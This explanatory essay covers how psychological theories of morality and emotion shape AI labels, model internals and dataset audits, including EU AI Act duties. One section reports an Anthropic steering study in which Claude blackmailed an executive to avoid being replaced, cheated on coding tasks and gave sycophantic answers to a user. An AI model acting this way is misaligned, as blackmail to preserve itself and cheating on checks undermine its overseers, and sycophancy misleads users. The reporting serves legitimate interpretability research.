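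Yu and colleagues didn't find the split either. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, as the theory predicts, but in 12 of them fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity was far from everything else. In both studies, the theory's categories can be read from the activations, but its larger structure doesn't show up. The structure that does show up differs, with care and sanctity apart in one study and paired in the other, possibly because of the texts or the method. The split isn't stable across cultures in people either, so its absence from a model isn't necessarily a flaw.

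Yu and colleagues conclude that the separate directions support several moral foundations over a single template of harm. This goes too far, because stories about exam cheating and stories about injured children use different words and describe different events. A model would separate them even if people condemned both for the harm they perceive. Elsewhere, Yu and colleagues write more carefully that the distances between foundations do not directly test the theory as an account of human morality.

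Defenders of the harm theory could even cite Reblitz-Richardson's other main result. The six moral directions had an average cosine similarity (where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical) of 0.26, compared with 0.01 for the six non-moral properties. The model evidently represents something that moral texts have in common. This could be perceived harm, but it could also be emotional charge, which the study did not control for.

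### 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Probes and clusters show what information a model holds. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens. The most detailed study of this kind on emotion is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2026.

The researchers began with a list of 171 emotion words, including "happy", "desperate" and "calm". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 stories about a character who felt that way, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. The researchers told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, thoughts and circumstances. They averaged the model's activations over each word's stories, starting from the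 50th token (a word or fragment), and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues. This gave them a direction, or "emotion vector", for each word.

The vectors also responded to text other than the stories. When a user's message about taking Tylenol gave the dose as 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, activity along the "terrified" vector was higher, evidently because the model represented the danger. The messages were otherwise identical, and the user sounded cheerful.

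The researchers then steered the model by adding a vector to its activations as it wrote. In one test, the model plays an AI assistant at a fictional company. The assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him 22% of the time. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and the same amount of the "calm" vector lowered it to 0%. The researchers used an early version because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test.

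On programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated in about 5% of attempts when the researchers suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they amplified it, sometimes with no sign of desperation in what it wrote. Amplifying the "loving" vector made the model more sycophantic. When a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, the model normally gave a polite list of reasons for doubt, but with "loving" amplified it replied, "Your art connects past, present and future in ways beyond understanding." Suppressing the vector made the reply blunter.

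These experiments are much better evidence that the model uses emotion concepts than a probe is. They also complicate the finding that the largest division among the model's activations is between positive and negative emotions. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect of "desperate" can't be due to negative emotion in general. The largest division need not be the one that matters most for a particular decision.

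The right name for the vector is less certain. The words it made more likely included "urgent" and "bankrupt", so someone who had started from a theory of motivation might have named it "pressure" or "nothing left to lose". Label sets raise the same question of construct validity.

### What the vectors say about emotion

The study can't establish how many emotions there are, because the researchers chose the words. Their list includes "sleepy", "stubborn" and "valiant", which few psychologists would call emotions, and the method still produced a vector for each. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the method would work for many other concepts, such as hunger.

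The arrangement of the vectors seems more informative. The pattern that explained the most variation among them (26%) correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the next (15%) correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Pleasantness and arousal are the two dimensions in Russell's theory. But the researchers weren't surprised, and they think a much simpler program that represents words by their use might show something similar. If so, the arrangement reflects how people write about emotions. Someone who thinks there are many distinct emotions could add that 59% of the variation lies outside those two patterns.

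The results fit more than one account of where emotions come from. Sofroniew and colleagues note a resemblance to the theory of constructed emotion, since the model has no evolved emotional circuitry and learned its emotion concepts from language and culture. The results show that such concepts can be learned from text, but basic emotion theorists could reply that people with innate emotions wrote the text. Both sides' central claims are about the body, the brain and the face, so they can't be tested on a system that has none of these. The vectors also mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad through a cheerful sentence.

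The steering results are evidence about Claude, which may be enough for a developer. To find out whether a chatbot will cheat under pressure, a developer doesn't need to know whether desperation is a basic human emotion.

### From internal categories to answers

Steering a theory's categories doesn't always change a model's output this much. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) had models sort the 60 statements of a standard Big Five questionnaire into the five traits. They identified the individual units ("neurons") in Llama 3 that responded most selectively to each trait, then set one trait's neurons to high activity and another's to low activity.

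Changing 30% of the neurons, a large intervention, made a probe detect the intended trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. But the model's own answers shifted to the intended trait in at most about half of cases, and sometimes shifted to a third trait that nobody had targeted.

The model's answer here was only the name of a trait, and even that didn't fully follow what the probe found. Behavior is less directly tied to the probe's findings, and the models' Big Five self-descriptions had already predicted it poorly. A developer who finds a clear "agreeableness" direction still has to test whether the chatbot behaves agreeably.

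### If the categories are already in the text

Base models are trained without a developer's rubric or moral labels, yet they already separate the moral foundations. In Reblitz-Richardson's study of one model's early training, probe accuracy was at chance before training, 73% after 1,000 steps and 97% after 5,000. The emotion vectors in Claude behaved similarly before and after its training as an assistant. These findings might suggest that the choice of theory hardly matters, because a model learns everybody's categories from ordinary text and the labels only name them.

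This is partly right. When annotators use familiar words such as "anger" or "unfair", a large model probably learns few new concepts from their labels. That is even more likely when another model supplies the labels, as Gemini did for the generated faces, because that model also learned its categories largely from existing text.

A model that has learned the categories of competing theories still has to use some and neglect others. Ordinary text supports moral foundations, morality as cooperation and perceived harm, but it doesn't determine which the model should use in a reply about a brother who sold the family boat. Labels and rubrics can settle that without teaching the model a new concept. In an example from the Anthropic study that is close to emotional reliance, a user says they have stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listens. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors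 were highly active in both the base and trained versions of Claude, but later training changed the response. The base version expressed concern but suggested "maintaining our special connection", while the trained version called the user's isolation a warning sign.

That training also made concepts such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active in Claude, and "playful" and "exuberant" less active, on neutral questions as well as upsetting ones. Yu and colleagues found that training as an assistant made care more distinct in one Llama model and all five foundations less distinct in one Qwen model. Neither study traces these changes to particular data, so they may have come from a rubric, preference pairs, or something unrelated to psychology.

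The objection is weakest for rewards, because developers impose the rules for deciding which behaviour to reinforce, such as the Bradley–Terry model and the simulated user's mood score. A model can't learn from text that its developers will add warmth and accuracy into one number, or treat disagreement between raters as random.

Web text includes personality quizzes, psychology textbooks and articles about moral foundations. A base model may have learned a theory's categories from people explaining the theory, in which case their presence in the model is poor evidence that everyday language contains them.

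### An experiment to separate the sources

Researchers could find out where a model's moral categories come from by varying the pretraining text and the labels independently. They would train two small models on the same general text, but for one model they would replace every document about moral foundations theory, including its questionnaires and datasets, with other documents of a similar kind. Short training runs might be enough, since the foundations became easy to detect within 5,000 steps in Reblitz-Richardson's study.

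They would then make several copies of each model and fine-tune them on the same conversations and replies. One copy would also learn to produce labels from moral foundations theory, another would learn labels from morality as cooperation, a third would learn the moral foundations labels in shuffled order, and a fourth would learn no labels. In a second round, each theory would also determine the corrected replies, as in real datasets. They would run the same tests on every copy: probes for both theories, clustering without labels, and new dilemmas where the two theories support different advice, such as the sale of the boat when the brother shares the money.

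| Result | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| The foundations are equally clear in every copy | Ordinary text |
| They are weaker in the model that never read about the theory | Writing about the theory |
| Each copy's advice follows the theory behind its labels | The labels |
| Shuffled labels change the advice just as much | Fine-tuning in general |

More than one of these could be true. The researchers would also need to repeat each run from different random starting points, since small models can differ by chance. They could also measure how many labelled examples each copy needs. If a model learns the foundation labels from 200 examples but needs 5,000 to learn the cooperation labels equally well, pretraining probably prepared it for the first theory.

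The tests of advice matter most because the labels could change the advice without changing the clusters or probes. A team that examined only the activations would then wrongly conclude that its choice of theory had made no difference.

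## How to audit the theory behind a dataset

An auditor of a dataset like those in the seven cases needs to find out whether the labels measure the construct they are meant to measure, and whether a rival theory would have led to a different model. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity has had limited attention in AI evaluation, so auditors often have to start from scratch.

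Suppose a company has 1,000 conversations with lonely users. Annotators recorded whether each user showed emotional reliance on the chatbot, then chose the better of two replies using a rubric that penalizes replies for encouraging reliance.

### Step 1: Write down the construct and its rivals

Even a person's height takes some defining. Jacobs and Wallach ask whether hair and shoes count, and point out that sitting height may matter more for someone who uses a wheelchair. Emotional reliance needs many more decisions of this kind. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, use a framework from political science that separates four levels:

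| Level | What it contains | The company's version |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the term | Missing the chatbot when it is offline, preferring it to friends, consulting it before every decision |
| Systematised concept | An explicit definition, tied to things one can observe | The user has reduced contact with other people in favour of the chatbot |
| Measurement instruments | Guidelines, annotators, rules for combining answers | Two pages of instructions, three annotators, majority vote |
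| Measurements | The results | "Reliant" or "not reliant" for each conversation |

Machine-learning teams often jump from the first level to the third. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular stereotype benchmarks that define a stereotype only in general terms. Crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype.

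Next, the auditor writes down at least one rival theory and what it would change. In a displacement theory, time with a chatbot replaces time with people and makes users lonelier. In a compensation theory, people turn to a chatbot because they are already lonely, and it may help them cope. Most of the surveys that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed can't show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first.

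If a user writes, "It's easier talking to you than to my flatmates," an annotator who believes in displacement would probably choose a reply suggesting that the user eat with the flatmates tonight, while one who believes in compensation would probably choose a reply with a question about what makes them hard to talk to.

The auditor should first check a random sample for pairs where the rival theory would lead to a different choice. If there are none in 100 pairs, the true share is probably below 3%, and the dispute matters little for this dataset.

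This step takes a few days and needs somebody who knows the research, and ideally some of the people the labels describe. Wallach and colleagues argue that outsiders can contribute more easily to a debate about a definition than to one about code. In their example of measuring text that demeans social groups, people with disabilities might point out that the definition doesn't cover text that calls them "inspirational". Writing the theory down exposes vague definitions and hidden disagreements within the team, but it can't show that the definition is right or that annotators followed it.

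### Step 2: Check what the labels measure

The auditor should check whether a label stays the same when nothing relevant has changed before asking what it measures. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that added up the wages a claimant received in the month starting on the date of the claim. Someone paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn twice their monthly salary. The developers could have caught this by moving the starting date and checking whether the calculated income changed. The company can run a similar check by having annotators label the same 100 conversations again a month later, with the answer options in a different order.

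Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of evidence for validity, and four of them do most of the work in an audit of labels:

| Kind of validity | What the company would check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the guidelines cover the whole definition and nothing else | Annotators count any thank-you as reliance |
| Convergent | Whether the labels agree with an established measure of the same construct | Users labelled "reliant" score no higher on a dependence questionnaire |
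| Discriminant | Whether the labels mostly track some other construct | The labels follow hours of use more closely than dependence |
| Predictive | Whether the labels predict something outside the conversation | Users labelled "reliant" see friends as often as other users do, then and later |

**Content validity** depends partly on what the measure includes. Income alone is a poor measure of socioeconomic status, because a wealthy artist may earn very little. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so it counts false arrests and misses crimes that didn't lead to an arrest. Content validity also depends on how the measure combines its parts. If the company's guidelines award a point for each of five signs of reliance, dropping a friend counts as much as saying "goodnight" to the chatbot.

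Testing **convergent validity** requires a second measure that has already been validated. The company could compare the labels with consenting users' scores on the five-question dependence scale that Wei, Chueng and Liu developed. Comparing them with another language model's labels would be cheaper but could give false reassurance. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about COMPAS, whose scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also treat arrests as crimes.

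When two measures disagree, the cause may be the definition or how annotators applied it. Wallach and colleagues suggest comparing the annotators' labels with those from a second instrument built on the same definition, such as a separately trained classifier. If those also disagree, the problem is probably in how the definition was applied.

**Discriminant validity** concerns whether the labels measure something other than what they are meant to. Suppose they correlate at 0.35 with the dependence questionnaire and at 0.70 with hours of use. The company would then be paying for labels that track hours of use more closely than dependence. A correlation of zero with hours would also be suspicious, since people who depend on a chatbot presumably use it more than average.

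Jacobs and Wallach note that **predictive validity** concerns usefulness more than meaning. It also differs from a classifier's accuracy at predicting the dataset's own labels. The company could ask users three months later how often they had seen friends. A steady decline in contact among "reliant" users would fit the displacement theory, while low but stable contact would fit compensation better. Neither pattern would establish a cause.

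Of the other three kinds, face validity is whether the results look plausible, and hypothesis validity is whether they agree with what researchers already know, such as that dependent users tend to be lonelier. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the measurements.

These checks can reveal that a label measures the wrong thing, but most of them need information about the users, which few annotation projects collect. The results also apply only to the setting in which the company ran the checks. Wallach and colleagues say a team must examine validity again whenever it uses an instrument in a new context.

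### Step 3: Compare languages and groups

Measurement errors can differ between groups. Men and women both exaggerate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more, according to research that Jacobs and Wallach cite. Averaging thousands of profiles would not remove the error, so the height gap between men and women would look larger than it is.

Psychologists describe the problem with an equation close to the one for the Big Five:

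answer = starting level + loading × construct + remainder

Researchers test measurement invariance in stages. First, the same questions must group together in every population. Then the loadings must match, so that a given increase in the construct has the same effect on the answers in each population. In the strictest test in common use, the starting levels of the answers must match too. Otherwise two equally dependent people could get different scores because they speak different languages.

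A simpler version works for labels. The auditor compares how annotators labelled users from two groups who have the same score on a trusted questionnaire. Suppose annotators labelled 20% of the English speakers "reliant" and 35% of equally dependent Polish speakers. They may have worked from translations that made ordinary Polish expressions sound desperate. With 200 users in each group, the margin of error on this 15-point gap is about 9 points, so the gap is probably real. With 30 in each group, the margin is about 22 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

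The method depends on the questionnaire working equally well in both languages. The dependence scale passed its tests across sex and stage of schooling, but those tests don't show whether it works equally well in Polish. They also can't detect a label that is wrong in the same way for everyone.

Comparing groups may require sensitive information, such as ethnicity or health. The European Union's AI Act already gave providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, extends that basis to other AI systems and models, where the processing is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards.

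### Step 4: Read the disagreement before averaging it

The auditor next needs every annotator's individual answers, with a code identifying who gave each one. A majority vote can hide the fact that annotators regularly confuse two labels, and an average can be a score nobody would give, as with the psychiatrists whose 2s and 4s averaged 3. The auditor can start by reading 50 disputed conversations along with the annotators' comments, which takes little effort.

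Statistics help when there are too many choices to read. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, estimated how much each annotator's choices depended on a given feature of the replies:

P(prefers reply A) = σ(constant + weightₐ × feature + length effect)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and each annotator *a* has their own weight. On average, annotators preferred replies in bulleted lists to replies in paragraphs. But the weights varied far more for this feature than for any other, and by the model's estimate, 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

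The company could estimate such weights for replies that suggest contacting a friend. If the average were close to zero, it could use the spread of the weights to tell whether annotators were indifferent or divided, provided each annotator had judged enough pairs.

Disagreement can therefore expose competing theories among the annotators, but not a theory they all share.

### Step 5: Relabel the data and train twin models

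To see how a shared theory affects annotators' choices, the auditor has them judge the same 1,000 pairs under a rubric based on compensation. Suppose their choices differ from the original ones on 180 pairs.

Some of the 180 differences will be noise. The auditor can measure the noise by having a comparable group relabel the pairs under the original rubric. If this relabeling changes 60 choices, the new rubric accounts for roughly two thirds of the differences, or slightly more.

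The auditor then trains two copies of the same chatbot with identical settings, one on each set of choices. Both get the same 820 undisputed choices. Afterwards, each answers 200 new messages for which the two theories recommend different replies, and graders who don't know which model wrote what count how many replies suggest contacting another person. Here are two possible results:

| | Displacement model | Compensation model | Difference | 95% margin of error |
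|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large difference | 136 of 200 (68%) | 82 of 200 (41%) | 27 points | ± 9 points |
| Negligible difference | 110 of 200 (55%) | 104 of 200 (52%) | 3 points | ± 10 points |

The margins cover only chance variation in the test messages. Training also introduces randomness, so the auditor should train each version several times and check that models from the same rubric resemble one another more than they resemble models from different rubrics.

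If the difference is large, the auditor makes a third version of the data by reversing 180 randomly chosen choices in the original, then trains a model on it. If this model also suggests contact only about 41% of the time, any 180 reversals might have had the same effect. If it stays near 68%, the difference probably comes from the theory. The chatbot's advice to lonely people would then depend on which side of an unsettled question in psychology its training data takes, though the experiment wouldn't show which side is right.

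A negligible difference is harder to interpret. With a margin of 10 points, the true difference could be as large as 13 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,100 test messages per model. The training may also have been too weak to change anything. The auditor can check this by comparing both models with the untrained chatbot on matters where the rubrics agree. If training clearly changed those replies but the two models still give lonely users the same advice, the company can reasonably spend its money on something other than choosing between the theories.

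The measured difference between twin models depends on which messages are used to test them. In a random sample where 18% of messages were disputed, a 27-point difference on the disputed messages would shrink to about 5 points overall, and a general benchmark might miss it. Comparing twin models also can't reveal an error that both rubrics share, such as the assumption that one message is enough to judge a friendship.

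Movva and colleagues ran a real experiment like this one. They trained a reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies. The model chose the safe reply in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the clearest contrast between a refusal and a reply that complied. Accuracy on the safety tests rose to 46.2%, while the other scores stayed within the margin of error. The researchers chose those pairs for their likely effect and tested a reward model instead of a chatbot, so a typical dispute between theories might change less.

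### When nobody wrote the theory down

All five steps are easier when the dataset has a rubric. Many preference datasets don't have one because their designers only asked people which reply was better. Two recent methods are meant to identify what those choices have in common.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse a training method called constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles (a "constitution") and a language model uses it to judge replies. The inverse method starts from the judgments and looks for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of them as possible. It has five stages:

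1. A language model reads each pair with the recorded choice and proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and votes for the first reply, the second or "not relevant".
5. The software drops principles that don't help or rarely apply, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

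The researchers first tested this method on 30 pairs they had built from three arbitrary rules, including a preference for cats over dogs and for lemon over raspberry ice cream. The inferred principles often matched the rules closely. In a harder test, they reversed people's choices in the AlpacaEval dataset, so that the reply people had rejected counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed choices on its own and 61% when given the inferred principles.

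The method can also suggest why groups differ. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, people born in one region favoured a particular model, and those born in another disliked a different model. The inferred principles suggested that the first group wanted concise replies and the second often wanted more detail. These explanations came from only 30 and 80 pairs, and the researchers had no separate pairs to test them on.

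Movva and colleagues convert both replies in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to describe each difference with about four of 32 possible features. A language model names the features from examples, rather than guessing the reason for the choice in each pair. A statistical model then estimates how each feature affects the choice after adjusting for length.

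Before paying for any labels, an auditor can check how the replies in each pair differ. This separates what a dataset can measure from what its annotators preferred. If both replies in every pair recommended seeing friends, no annotator could express a view on that advice. PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, both asked people to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the replies came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether they answered at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four deliberately varied replies, which differed more in substance.

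The features achieved about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. They matched 60% of annotators' written explanations for their choices, compared with 33% for randomly selected features. Some preferences conflicted between datasets. Jokes made a reply more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic. A combination of these datasets therefore probably contains different ideas of what makes a good conversation.

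In their own comparison, Movva and colleagues found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as the inverse constitutional method did. They also found that Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals, a pattern the other method missed.

Neither method shows why people chose as they did. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, and that a short list must leave things out. They found that a principle favouring "overly lengthy" replies matched about 57% of choices on Chatbot Arena, but presumably few visitors meant to reward excessive length. Their method is also hard to test on data that reflect the language model's own preferences, because the model reproduces those choices without being given any principles.

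A feature can also suggest the wrong theory. In Community Alignment, annotators were 34 percentage points less likely to choose replies that emphasised sustainability. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues thought this was probably because sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely reason, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

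Using either method, the auditor might find that annotators in the company's data favour replies that mention friends. The annotators might do this because they believe in displacement, or because such replies sound responsible to them. The auditor can use the finding to draft candidate theories for step 1, then ask annotators about them.

### Datasheets and Article 10

An audit goes faster if the designers recorded their assumptions when they made the dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for this purpose, which accompany a dataset and explain why and how people made it. *TechOps* (2025), which offers documentation templates for the EU AI Act, notes that such structured records support audits.

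A datasheet can list the number of annotators and their pay without mentioning psychology. The company's should also include:

- its definition of emotional reliance, and the displacement theory behind it
- the compensation theory, with examples of pairs on which the two disagree
- the exact wording annotators saw, and their individual answers
- the languages and groups in which nobody has checked the labels.

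The exact wording would have helped users of BRIGHTER, whose raw English ratings are for "fear/anxiety" while the published label is "fear".

European law will soon require some of this. The European Commission's *Article 10*, part of the AI Act, requires providers of high-risk systems to have data practices that cover design choices, labelling and the formulation of assumptions about what "the data are supposed to measure and represent". The data must also suit the geographical and behavioural setting in which people will use the system, which gives providers a reason to carry out step 3. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to include datasheets, labelling procedures and the reasons for key design choices.

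A company that sells software for scoring job applicants' personalities would therefore have to write down what its labels are supposed to measure. Article 10 doesn't explicitly require it to name a rival theory. A provider could satisfy the wording about assumptions by stating that a scowl measures anger, although a regulator might then ask whether such data were suitable. Even so, a written assumption gives critics a specific claim to challenge.

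These duties don't apply yet. The July 2026 amendment moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review explains. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a date of 2 August 2028. The amending regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

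Article 10 also doesn't cover general-purpose models as such, including those behind most chatbots. Their providers have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, which regulators have been able to enforce since August 2026. *Article 53*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The closest wording to Article 10's is in Annex XI, which, as reproduced on the same site, requires providers to record key design choices and the assumptions behind them. OpenAI's theory of emotional reliance could fall under this requirement, but giving the documentation to regulators wouldn't make it available to psychiatrists.

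If another company builds a hiring tool on such a model, the tool is high-risk and Article 10 applies to the data used to develop it. It is less clear how far Article 10 applies to the original model's preference data.

### Cost, the auditor's own theory and usefulness

Jacobs and Wallach concede that checking validity takes time. Relabelling the company's 1,000 pairs with three annotators, at two minutes a pair, would take 100 hours. Training small twin models is now fairly cheap, but following users for three months costs much more. A team with little money can still write down its theory, look for disputed cases in a sample and keep each annotator's answers. Together, these three steps catch many of the problems in the seven cases. Wallach and colleagues recommend a higher standard of evidence when the stakes are high, so a company that labels suicidal users has less excuse for stopping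 at these three steps than one that sorts film reviews.

Auditors have theories too, and the rival theories they choose to compare limit what they can find. Someone who compares Ekman's six emotions with a list of 27 won't test whether emotions have fixed expressions at all. The inferred principles and features have a similar bias, because a language model puts them into words. One remedy is to have a supporter of each theory write its rubric, and to have all of them predict, before training starts, how the twin models will behave. The audit still won't be neutral, and it will miss any theory that nobody thought to include. But a 27-point difference between the twins is informative whichever theory the auditor prefers.

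The most serious objection is that a label can be useful even if the theory behind it is false. The Bradley–Terry model describes raters poorly but still helps to train good chatbots. Wallach and colleagues often hear that current evaluations "kind of work", and they answer that this is no longer enough as AI spreads into more real situations. That answer is inadequate for a company whose "anger" label reliably identifies customers about to cancel, because the company has good evidence for that use. It could avoid the dispute about anger by renaming the label "likely to cancel".

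The defence fails when people use the label for something nobody tested, such as judging an employee's temper. It is also weaker for rewards than for labels. Jacobs and Wallach describe how schools manipulated their scores and teachers taught to the test once test results determined funding and jobs, which made the scores less informative. Reinforcement learning deliberately applies the same pressure thousands of times. A mood score or reliance rubric that matched clinicians' judgments before training may no longer match them on the trained model's replies. A developer who relies on its usefulness therefore has to test it again after training, against an outcome that was not part of the reward.
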